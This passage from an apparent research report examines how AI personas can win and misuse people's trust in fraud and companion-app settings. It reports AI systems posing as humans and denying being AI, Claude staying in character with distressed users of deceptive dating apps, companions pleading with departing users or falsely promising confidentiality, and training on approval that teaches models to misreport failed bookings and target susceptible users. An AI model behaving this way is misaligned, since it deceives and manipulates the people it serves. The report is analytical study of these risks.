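| Measure | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Higher for the AI | 0.004 |
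| Feeling of connection | Higher for the AI | 0.020 |
| Reliability | No clear difference | 0.076 |
| Trust in online conversation | No clear difference | 0.085 |
| Overall trust | Higher for the AI | 0.007 |
| Installed the app | 46% for the AI, 18% for the human | None given |

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if participants trusted the two partners equally, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The AI's lead was clearest on feelings, such as whether participants thought it would want to listen to them. The lead was less clear on whether they expected the AI to keep its promises, which would matter more to an investor. One participant called the AI "a very good listener", and another found its company "almost addictive".

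Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI and the rest to the human. The extra conversation might explain much of the extra trust. An AI has an advantage here because it can reply at any hour and never gets bored. But the gap also depends on how much effort the human partners made, and they were university people who did this as part of their regular work.

The human partners in the experiment had received six hours of training. A real scam worker may have months of practice and a supervisor who carries a baton, so the researchers expect real scammers would do better. But a real worker with a hundred other chats open might well do worse. The experiment compares an AI with lightly trained amateurs, so it doesn't show whether the AI would beat a professional.

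The compliance result is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Of the 22 participants, about ten (46%) installed the app when the AI asked and four (18%) when the human asked. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but give no test for it. Each participant received both requests, so whether the difference is significant depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If none of the four did, it would arise about 18% of the time.

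The two partners also recommended different apps. The human recommended a puzzle app, and the AI recommended a productivity app that it said it had helped to improve. Some participants may have preferred the productivity app, or been happier to try something a friend had worked on. Swapping the apps for half of the participants would have shown how much the difference mattered.

Ten of the 32 people who started the main study withdrew, for lack of time or interest. Those who stayed may have enjoyed the conversations more than most people would. If all ten had stayed and refused both requests, the compliance rates would have been about 31% and 13%. The withdrawals make the rates themselves uncertain, but they don't easily explain the gap between them, since every participant talked with both partners.

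The request was harmless, since the app was safe and available from an official store. Many people would try an app for a friendly researcher but would not send the same researcher $5,000. Both partners had also introduced themselves as part of the study team, so some participants may have trusted the university more than the person texting them. This could have raised compliance with both partners, and it means the experiment did not test personal trust alone.

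Afterwards, the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI and asked participants to identify it. Twenty of the 22 were right. Guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so participants must have noticed real differences between their partners, although the researchers attributed the result to hindsight. Some had briefly suspected the AI during the week, when it forgot their name or introduced itself twice, but they accepted its apology for being forgetful. One participant wrote that they couldn't believe their "new friend wasn't real."

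The commercial safeguards did not prevent any of this. In separate trials, the researchers set up models from three companies to play a human, and none disclosed that it was an AI when asked. Message filters also failed to detect the trust-building stage, since most of it is friendly conversation. The researchers informed the companies in August 2025. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the results may not apply to the safeguards or social skills of current systems.

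### A dating network run mostly by AI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how a studio in China used Anthropic's model Claude to build more than 20 dating apps that were advertised as fully human, and to run AI personas on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people. They exchanged about 2.36 million messages, an average of no more than 94 per user, or nearly seven a day.

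At Koorimannil's rate of a hundred chats at a time, talking to 25,000 people at once would take 250 workers, close to the number who did this work in the Myanmar division. The users weren't all online together, so the studio might have needed fewer workers, but it would have had to house or pay them. The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed still thought AI was too expensive to replace trafficked workers, but that was no longer true for at least this one operator.

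The studio still needed about one real person for every three AI personas, and it paid these workers for messages, video calls and following users on social media. A user who had seen one match on video had good reason to think the others were real too. Even the workers chose their replies from three that a smaller model suggested. The software also invented likes and visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

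In a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character. The operator's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and nothing in a conversation showed that the user was paying or had been deceived about the app. This partly explains why Claude didn't refuse from the start, but not why it continued after identifying the harm. Frightened users needed a real person to turn to, and the persona let them believe they already had one.

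The apps made money by limiting free messages and selling more, so users paid to continue the relationship and did not have to believe in an investment. Anthropic does not report how much users spent. The case is strong evidence that AI can keep up deceptive personal conversations on a large scale, but it does not show how much users trusted the personas or what else they would have done for them.

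Other dating sites use people for similar work. ICIJ (2026), a network of investigative journalists, reports that some sites use marketing firms whose "chat operators" build up models' profiles and translate their love notes in real time. The sites deny paying models to pose as genuine dates. ICIJ also cites US figures for 2025 of over 70,000 romance scam reports and $1.47 billion in losses, an average of about $21,000 per report.

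### What membership of a group might add

None of this evidence involves a persona that a whole community knows and that asks its members for money. The participants in the seven-day experiment talked to their partners in private, and the dating apps matched people with personas one at a time. We can therefore only infer how personal trust and group-based trust would combine.

Membership in a group would probably save a persona much of the early work of building a relationship. Most people ignore a message from an unknown number, but people in a parents' group expect to hear from other parents. The persona would also learn a lot before its first private conversation, because members tell the group who is ill, who has lost a job and whose daughter is getting married. It could ask a woman about her father's operation even if she had never mentioned it to the persona.

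Other group members would also add to the trust and to the pressure to comply. A woman who has watched the persona comfort her neighbours for six months has evidence of its kindness beyond her own chats. If she refuses its request, she may worry about what those neighbours will think, whereas she can block a stranger without anyone knowing.

A community assistant that discloses it is an AI could also combine the two kinds of trust. It might ask a parishioner every evening how she is coping since her husband died, and one day ask her to donate to the church's roof repairs. Because she knows it is a machine, she may give it less than she would give a friend, as people did with the supposed AIs in the bargaining experiment. But the parish's name and months of attention might outweigh that. The participants in the seven-day experiment thought they were talking to a person, so their results don't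 tell us much about how far she would trust the assistant.

### When members compare notes

Scammers try to keep their targets away from other people. Workers told Gressel and colleagues that they moved targets to private messaging apps and persuaded them to delete their dating apps. In a Cambodian operation that mixed romance with fake investments, some messages told targets to keep the conversations secret, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Another gang used ChatGPT to write fake confidentiality agreements, which OpenAI says were meant to discourage victims from seeking outside help.

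This is much harder in a group whose members already talk to each other, and it gets harder quickly as the number of targets grows. Suppose any two members a persona has approached have a 1% chance each month of finding out that it approached them both, independent of every other pair. Five targets make ten pairs, so the chance that at least one pair finds out in a given month is about 10%. Twenty targets make 190 pairs, which raises the chance to about 85%. A gang with 20 victims in 20 countries faces little of this risk.

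Learning what a persona has told other people helps only if the stories conflict or the secrecy itself looks suspicious. If a persona has told three people that it wants to marry them, one conversation among them could end the fraud. If it has offered all three the same investment on the same terms, the agreement may reassure them, as it reassured Eron's investors to hear that others were being paid. A group is therefore likely to be better at exposing a false romance or private emergency than a false investment that everyone discusses openly.

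AI could make contradictions rarer, because software can record what a persona has told each member, while a human fraudster has to remember it or look it up. But the AI in the seven-day experiment forgot a name and introduced itself twice. A person dealing with it alone accepted its apology, but several members of a group might be less forgiving if they talked and learned that each had heard a similar one.

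The researchers could test this by giving the same persona to groups of friends. They had told their participants not to discuss the study with anyone until it was over. If they let only half of the groups discuss it, the difference in how many people installed the app would show whether conversation protects people or helps persuade them.

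## Why victims stay silent and defend the deceiver

People can end a fraud by comparing notes, but only if someone first admits to a doubt or a loss. Many victims never tell anyone who could act on it, and some keep defending the person who took their money. An AI persona would strengthen some of their reasons for doing so more than others.

### How often victims report fraud

*Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021) estimated from a government survey that 14% of fraud victims told the police and 77% told family or friends. Of those who told family or friends, about 36% seem to have told nobody else.

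Newer surveys give similar results. In a 2025 Gallup survey of Americans, 18% of scam victims had contacted state or local police, 13% a federal body, and 55% a bank or other financial institution, according to Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026). Leppert reports that in an April 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 74% of adults who had lost money to an online scam or attack had not told law enforcement. For England and Wales, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* cites an estimate that victims report one fraud in seven.

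None of these figures is specific to affinity fraud, and Morgan's survey found too few investment fraud victims to give a rate for them.

Morgan found that victims of "relationship and trust" fraud, which includes fake romances and impostors posing as relatives, told the police 37% of the time, compared with 10% for fraud involving products and services. This is surprising if emotional closeness keeps people quiet. These victims also lost the most on average, $3,610, and victims with larger losses were more likely to report. But a woman who reports a fake boyfriend doesn't lose a real relationship, whereas one who reports a man from her church still has to face his mother there.

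Many victims stay silent because they expect nothing to come of reporting. In the Gallup survey, 75% said they hadn't reported because they didn't think it would help them get their money back. (This is presumably 75% of those who didn't report, since more than half of all victims had told a bank.) They are often right. The BBC's *Fraud victims 'are being failed' by justice system* compares an estimated 4.1 million frauds in England and Wales in one year with fewer than 13,000 prosecutions, or fewer than one for every 300. One victim who had lost £4,000 said the Serious Fraud Office told him, "when it hits a million, then we'll be interested."

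Harvey, Kerr and colleagues (2014) interviewed that man and 30 others for *Understanding victims of financial crime*, a study for the UK's financial regulator. Some of the others said they wouldn't report a small fraud again, and might even discourage friends from doing so. A fraudster who tells a congregation that the authorities don't care about people like them may therefore be repeating what members have already learned from experience.

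### Shame and blame

Victims also have good reason to expect blame. In AARP and the FINRA Foundation's *Blame and Shame in the Context of Financial Fraud* (2022), 32% of 1,000 American adults agreed that fraud victims bear much of the responsibility for what happened to them. AARP's *words matter* reports that 53% of respondents in the same project regarded victims as culpable. The figures probably differ because the questions were worded differently, so neither precisely measures how many people blame victims.

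In the same project, researchers found that 95% of the social media discussion they examined showed compassion towards victims. But kind people can make a victim feel blamed without meaning to. A daughter who asks her father "How could you have let this happen?" may be frightened for him, but he hears only that he was a fool.

Some of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed had hidden the fraud from their partners. When victims did tell someone, that person often treated the fraud as poor judgement rather than a crime, which made the victims more ashamed and caused arguments at home. All 31 interviewees had already been in contact with the regulator, so the study probably understates how strongly shame silences people. Most of the frauds also began with a call from a stranger, whereas a victim of affinity fraud may have to confess to people who invested because he did.

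### Loyalty, hope and guilt

A victim can suspect a fraud and still want to keep the fraudster's friendship. Most interviewees had challenged the fraudster at some point. The fraudster often got angry or upset, or broke off contact, and the victims then felt they had to repair the relationship to have any hope of seeing their money again. One man would send an angry email, hear nothing for days or weeks, and then be "almost pleased to hear from them again". Others pretended to go along with the fraudster once they knew the truth, and some of them felt guilty about lying.

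In a Ponzi scheme, the hope of repayment may give a member who suspects the truth a selfish reason to keep quiet. He might still get his money out as long as new money comes in, whereas a call to the police could freeze the scheme's money. Keeping quiet may protect his savings at the expense of people who join later.

Fraudsters also exploit people's reluctance to harm others. One salesman offered a man in his early seventies shares supposedly based on inside information about the airline easyJet, and warned him that people could lose their jobs if he told anyone. In a congregation, the fraudster hardly needs to give such a warning. If the investment is supposed to pay for the church school, a member who considers reporting it can easily imagine the school closing and newspapers writing about her church. The SEC says members often try to settle these frauds among themselves, which fits this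 explanation, but the surveys don't measure this motive, so we can't tell how common it is.

Victims can feel guilty for having doubted the fraudster as well as for having helped him. A woman Harvey and colleagues call Michelle put £15,000 into a foreign exchange scheme. After a friend said it didn't sound right, she accused the company of fraud and asked for her money back. It paid her £17,500. She decided she had misjudged the company, invested the money again a few months later and encouraged a friend to invest too. Then the regulator closed the company's website and she lost everything.

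By then Michelle had a friend to answer to. Someone in her position has to admit both her own loss and her part in someone else's, and the second may be harder. Rantala found that the collapse of Wincapita destroyed relationships between members and the people they had invited, and the police files mention divorces and suicides. Recruiters stood to lose a lot when the truth came out, but this is only indirect evidence that guilt kept them quiet beforehand, since most apparently believed in the club until it closed.

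### How Wincapita's members took the bad news

Wincapita, the Finnish investment club, kept operating for more than five months after a television report questioned it in September 2007. Many members later told the police that the coverage had strengthened their faith in the club. The authorities hadn't visibly reacted, so these members concluded that officials had looked into it and found nothing wrong. Rantala doesn't say how many members gave this account, and people explaining to the police why they stayed in a fraud have a reason to make their decision sound sensible.

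Their reasoning would have been sound if the authorities had been likely to stop a fraud quickly. Suppose a member thought there was a 50% chance that Wincapita was a fraud. If the authorities shut down nine out of ten such frauds within five months, five months without action from them should lower that estimate to about 9%. But if they shut down only one in ten, it should fall only to about 47%.

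The Finnish authorities were much closer to the second case. The financial supervisor had decided that autumn that, on the information available, Wincapita was outside its remit. The police had no pressing reason to investigate while nobody had lost money, and they could learn little about the club because only members could see its website. The members' silence therefore helped keep the authorities from acting, and the members were reassured when the authorities did not act.

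Individual enquiries can go wrong in the same way. A retired academic whom Harvey and colleagues call Kenneth phoned the UK regulator because his bank was worried about his payments. The regulator told him it couldn't vouch for the company, which was outside its jurisdiction. He kept investing and eventually lost about £150,000. Other interviewees also took an unclear answer from an official, an accountant or a friend as a sign that the investment was sound. They had hoped from the start that it was, so they could take any answer short of a clear warning as reassurance.

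After Hannu Kailajärvi shut the website down and fled, several Wincapita members refused to accept that the club had been a fraud, even when the police showed them clear evidence, and some of them spread conspiracy theories. A consumer advocate interviewed for the AARP and FINRA Foundation project described romance scam victims who also refused to accept that they had been deceived, long after the scammer had gone. Accepting the evidence would have meant losing a friend or partner as well as the money, and the Finnish members might have had to apologise to everyone they had invited.

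### The Washington pastor

Prosecutors in Washington State allege that a pastor, Cristian Popescu, portrayed asking for one's money back as a spiritual failing. Popescu led Passion for Christ Church in Kirkland and was the founder and chief executive of Followone, which he described as an online marketplace and social network. He has pleaded not guilty to ten counts of wire fraud and five of money laundering, and his trial is due to begin on 21 December 2026.

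According to the indictment quoted in The Christian Post's *Pastor allegedly bilked $13M from parishioners* (2026), Popescu took at least $13 million from more than 30 investors, many of them his parishioners. He allegedly told them that God had chosen them to invest, that the investment would further the church's mission, and that they could withdraw their money whenever they liked. Prosecutors say he urged them to use their retirement accounts and their children's college savings, then moved more than $4.5 million to himself and his family. The US Attorney's Office called the company's platform a "web of non-functional screens".

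The same office alleges that when investors asked for their money back, Popescu invoked his position in the church, became irate and told them they were demonically possessed, according to KIRO 7's *Pastor of Kirkland church indicted for wire fraud, money laundering* (2026).

If this is true, the investors had to either drop the subject or risk their standing in the church, and with it the people they would normally turn to for advice. The claim that God had chosen them would have made questioning the pastor harder, because anyone who believed it would have had to doubt a divine instruction before doubting the accounts. Prosecutors say the lies began by July 2015, more than eleven years before the arraignment. The reported allegations don't show how much of that time was due to fear of the pastor and how much to investors being content with the fake portfolios he allegedly gave them.

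### Chatbots that take the user's side

Popescu's investors could have talked to somebody outside the church. An AI persona might weaken that protection without threats, by siding with a user whenever she falls out with people who are worried about her.

The best evidence for this comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, published in Science in 2026. They tested 11 language models on requests for personal advice and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts.

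The researchers then ran experiments with more than 2,400 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less inclined to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again.

Suppose a woman's sister calls her new investment a scam, they quarrel, and the woman asks her AI companion who was right. If the companion takes her side, even without mentioning the investment, she may not call her sister back, and her sister was the person most likely to stop the next payment.

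However, the conflicts in these experiments weren't about fraud, and the researchers measured people's intentions soon after the conversation, not whether they later reconciled. Sycophancy can also work against a fraudster, because a chatbot may agree with a man who says he thinks his broker is a crook. The danger is greatest for people who want the investment to be real, as Harvey and colleagues' interviewees did.

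Experiments can't show how often such conversations happen in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues for Anthropic, used automated analysis to look for signs of "disempowerment" in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The study uses the term when a conversation could leave users with false beliefs or value judgements that aren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values.

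| Severe potential for | Rate |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Distorted value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions out of line with the user's values | About 1 in 6,000 |

Milder forms were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Rates were higher when people talked about relationships and other personal matters. The patterns included Claude confirming users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, and passing firm moral judgement on people it knew only from the user's description, who could easily include a worried sister.

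These are rates of potential harm, because the researchers couldn't see what users did after closing the chat. The sample also came from a general assistant that people use for work and homework as well as for advice. A companion app, where most conversations are personal, could have higher rates, but the study doesn't measure them.

Users tended to rate the potentially disempowering conversations more highly than others. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's judgements or suggestions, which suggests regret. But they stayed high when users seemed to have acted on false beliefs. Those users resemble the Wincapita members who rejected the police evidence, except that nobody had set out to deceive these users.

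### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

Some people have organised to defend an AI persona. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. Users campaigned again in early 2026, after OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company retired it as planned, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

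In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the first campaign. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o and found that its replacement didn't do the job as well. Others had come to regard it as a unique companion. Many were angry that OpenAI had given them no choice, and Lai found that this helped turn private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. OpenAI said that users valued the model's warmth and wanted more time to move their creative projects.

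These are ordinary reasons to object when a company withdraws something. People also campaign to save a local pub, and nobody concludes that the landlord has exploited them. The users knew that GPT-4o was an AI. Those who said it helped them to write or get through a bad week were describing their own experience, which they knew better than their critics did. Wincapita's defenders, by contrast, were factually wrong, because no trading had ever taken place. OpenAI was also trying to retire the model, so the campaigners weren't shielding a company that wanted to keep them hooked.

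Attachment becomes evidence of exploitation when someone uses it to get money or obedience on terms the user would refuse if she knew the truth. The dating apps that passed off AI personas as human meet that test. Grief over losing GPT-4o does not meet it by itself. OpenAI withdrew an update to the model in April 2025 because it was too flattering, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that users may like a model partly because it flatters them. These are good reasons to examine what GPT-4o told people, but users' loyalty doesn't show whether it exploited them.

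The campaigns do show that a persona's defenders can find one another and act together, even when its owner wants to withdraw it. If a parish had to switch off an assistant because someone had tampered with it, some parishioners might well defend it. The GPT-4o figures suggest they would be a small minority, but the people who rely most on an assistant may also be those it could harm most.

### AI as the outsider

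A chatbot can also be the outsider that a victim needs. People may find it easier to confide in because it doesn't belong to the congregation, has no money in the scheme and won't tell other members. In *It's only a computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had people answer personal questions from a virtual interviewer. Those who believed it was fully automated were less afraid of disclosing things about themselves than those who believed a person was controlling it. A victim who is too ashamed to tell his daughter might therefore tell a chatbot.

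Many people already ask AI chatbots whether something is a scam. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. The company has an interest in that comparison, which is based on the number of conversations rather than the money saved or lost. A single conversation might save one person $50,000 or help a scammer rob a hundred people.

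AI can also change beliefs that people hold firmly. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports a study in which 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, and a chatbot responded to that evidence in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect persisted two months later. The chatbot could address each person's own reasons, which a general warning about fraud can't do. But most participants still believed the theory to some degree, and unlike some fraud victims, they hadn't invested their retirement savings in it or persuaded relatives to do the same.

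Kenneth's case suggests what such an adviser would have to do. When the US regulator told him that one of the companies was fraudulent, he cut it off at once but was soon paying others involved in the same fraud. Later he refused to pay any more but stayed in touch with the fraudsters until an investment banker at his bank read his documents. The banker offered to check with colleagues in Panama, told him gently that he didn't think the investment was genuine, and advised him to cut off contact, which Kenneth did. A chatbot could read the same documents in seconds, but the victim would have to supply them and might leave out the worst parts.

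It would also have to be independent of the seller, because an assistant that the fraudster recommends is no better than the other investors he suggests calling. And it would have to give a clear answer. If Kenneth had asked a chatbot about his gold mine and it had accurately replied that it couldn't confirm whether the company was legitimate, he would probably have kept paying, as he did after the regulator told him much the same.

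## Whether an AI system could misuse trust without a fraudster

Every fraud described so far was committed by someone who wanted money. But an AI system might gain people's trust and then harm them even if nobody intends fraud. A company may earn more as its users grow more attached to a chatbot. Training may reward a model for manipulating people, because manipulation can earn good ratings. Users may also copy a persona they like and pass it on, much as people pass on chain letters.

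Only the learned manipulation is clearly misalignment, because neither the developer nor the operator intended it. A company that instructs its chatbot to plead with departing users is misusing it if the pleading exploits them. But if the company only trained the chatbot to keep conversations going and it learned to plead on its own, the pleading is misalignment, even if the company likes the results. Personas that users spread are a mixed case, because the model may behave in ways its developer never wanted, but people do the spreading.

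### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

Companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so most of them earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied users' goodbyes, the moment when the app's interest conflicts most plainly with the user's. In data from three chatbots, 12% to 23% of conversations contained a goodbye, as did more than half of the longest conversations.

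The researchers tested six popular apps with 200 goodbyes each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether the reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

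About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion. In 13%, the companion acted as if it could stop the user from going, for instance by grabbing the user's arm. The researchers' headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app. Including it lowers the figure to 31%. Their abstract calls these "real farewells", although a language model wrote the user's side of every conversation.

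De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some platforms actively exploit users' goodbyes. The audit is good evidence of what the companions write, but not of why. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters, and Character.AI advertises millions of characters created by its users. A character written as a jealous vampire may try to stop a user from leaving because that fits its author's description. Flourish sold no paid extras and its replies never pleaded with users to stay, which fits the idea that revenue is the cause, but it is only one app. Chai, which shows advertisements, had fewer than half as many manipulative replies as Replika, which doesn't.

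To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies and could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A plain, friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
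| Grabbing the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered it | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| A claim that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

The hint produced about 16 times as many messages as the plain goodbye (the researchers' abstract gives "up to 14×"), but that added less than a minute and a half of conversation. People stayed because the hint made them curious, or because several of the other replies made them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves.

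The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% did so politely or otherwise softened their reply. One reassured the companion that it had "been more than enough". These people found it awkward to leave a machine after only 15 minutes with it. The same awkwardness is much stronger for a member of a congregation who wants to see audited accounts.

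However, the effect of the hint doesn't seem to depend on trust. In another experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Cliffhangers keep people watching a television series in much the same way, without requiring them to trust the characters. Guilt might work better on someone who has talked to the same companion for a year, but the experiments were too short to test that.

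Another 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 74 out of 100 for the grabbed arm, 46 for a neutral goodbye and 43 for the hint. So the hint, which held people longest, made them no more likely to say they would quit than a neutral goodbye did. If these answers predict what people would do, a company that watches only usage and cancellations will tend to drop the crude tactics and keep the subtle one, even if nobody there thinks of it as manipulation.

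Some AI companies say they don't want relationships of this kind, but not every operator who builds on their models follows their wishes. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei warns against AI girlfriends and boyfriends*, quotes Anthropic's president as saying that "Claude can never be your manager or your therapist or your partner." Six months earlier, the studio with the dating apps had Claude playing thousands of partners, and Claude stayed in character even with some users in acute distress.

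### The sale of Character.AI

A user's attachment to a companion also has value to whoever buys the company. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports, citing a filing by the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office, that the platform then had about 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it.

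*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, the brand and the AI models, with a bid of over $32 million. The buyer will also get users' accounts, characters and chat histories. Disney is paying $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expects to complete them around the end of the month.

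Smirks and Pangs was one day old when Character.AI chose it to open the bidding. The judge approved the choice on condition that the company reveal who was behind Smirks and Pangs, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) examines the contract that the two companies signed in November, before the auction raised the price. The contract called for a court order allowing the chats to move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI's promises about privacy consents, age checks and minors expired when the sale closed, and the buyer made no promises about how it would handle privacy or safety afterwards. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had asked in October for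 nine conditions on any sale of users' data. An earlier template for the contract contained none of them (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026).

By late November, 42 attorneys general were asking the court to reject the terms of the sale. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The chats include conversations about self-harm and eating disorders with characters posing as therapists and doctors, and the company's records link each chat to a profile and an internet address. The attorneys general argued that the deal would not stop the buyer from reselling this data.

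Character.AI has since answered part of the complaint, saying that no accounts of under-18s will transfer and that the buyer is committed to its safety and privacy standards. The accounts that do transfer could still include those of children who gave a false age, and a commitment in a press release is harder to enforce than one in a contract. Nguyen (2026) reported in *Keeping Kids Safe* that a court-appointed monitor is also reviewing the proposed sale of the chats.

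Many users may have confided in these characters under a false promise of privacy. According to the Justice Department's filing, when someone asked the chatbot whether conversations were private, it called itself "a safe, confidential space" and said it would share nothing without permission. But the company's privacy policy, which the filing calls "ambiguous", suggested that the company could sell at least some chats. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a "therapist" character that told testers from two consumer groups, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

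Probably nobody at Character.AI wrote that sentence. Therapists promise confidentiality, so a language model playing a therapist is likely to promise it too. If the company didn't intend this, it was misalignment, and it is the nearest thing to a real case of trust gained through deception that no person intended. The evidence is limited because the quotations come from tests and legal filings, which don't show how many users asked the question or how many would have kept quiet if told the truth.

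The sale also resembles the handovers in scam centres, where a new worker takes over a character and inherits the victim's trust. A woman who has told a character about her eating disorder will find the same character in January, with its memory of what she said, but under a different owner. At $32 million, the whole business costs about $1.50 per American account, whereas a romance-baiting gang would need weeks of labour to build a relationship like that.

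The resemblance ends there, because Character.AI announced the sale publicly, adult users can stop using the app, and there is no evidence that the buyer plans to exploit anyone. Closing the service and deleting the chats would have protected users' secrets, but some users would have lost a companion they cared about.

### How training on approval can reward deception

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes a reply, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The grader may be a person, another AI model or an automatic check. Sometimes users provide the score by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down.

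Suppose a man asks an assistant to book a flight, but the booking system is down. If the assistant says so, he gives it a thumbs up 30% of the time. If it says the flight is booked, he gives it a thumbs up 90% of the time, because he rates the reply now and won't find out it was false until he gets to the airport. At first the model gives the false reply by accident, once in a hundred attempts. A simple training rule then multiplies how often the model gives each reply by that reply's approval rate, and rescales the results to total 100%. The false reply is approved three times as often, so its odds triple each round. The model gives it about 45% of the time after four rounds and 88% after six.

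Real training methods are more complicated, but they tend to have the same effect. This doesn't require any intent to deceive. It happens because the training never compares the model's reply with the facts.

Training on user approval can also reward a model for treating susceptible people differently. Suppose everyone approves of honest replies 60% of the time, while manipulative replies get 95% approval from the most susceptible 2% of users and 10% from everybody else. A model that manipulates everyone gets about 12% approval, so training would quickly discourage that. But a model that can recognise the susceptible users and manipulates only them gets 60.7%, slightly more than it would get by always being honest. The other 98% of users see only honest replies.

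Williams, Carroll and colleagues found both effects in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained small models, mainly a version of Meta's Llama 3, to win approval from simulated users played by another language model. The models learned to report failed bookings as successful and to encourage people in harmful habits such as drug use. When only 2% of the simulated users approved of manipulative replies, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with the rest. Mixing in safety training, or having another model filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings. In others these measures backfired, and sometimes they only made the manipulation subtler.

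Workers in scam centres also drop sceptical targets and concentrate on trusting ones, but they were taught to. The models in this experiment came to make a similar distinction without being taught to.

The experiment is two years old and used models far weaker than current ones. The researchers decided how susceptible the simulated users were and gave the models clues about this, so the results show that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does in real products. Companies also combine users' ratings with other rewards. Still, OpenAI traced the over-flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the basic problem has occurred outside a laboratory.

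Besides learning a few tricks that please users, a model may learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader wants and supplying it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader.

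This suggests that training strengthened a tendency to serve the grader, even against the people the model was supposed to help. It doesn't show that the models were hostile to users, because the only conflict with users was the one the researchers set up. A product that has gone through safety training may also behave differently.

The effect of such a tendency on users would depend on the grader. If the grader is a test that checks whether computer code runs, the model might write code that passes the test but fails in use. Graders that reward long conversations are more worrying here. A companion trained on them could keep a lonely man talking until three in the morning, while its developer sincerely believed that he stayed because the companion helped him. But Højmark and colleagues didn't study companions or measure trust, so this remains a guess.

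### Personas that users copy and spread

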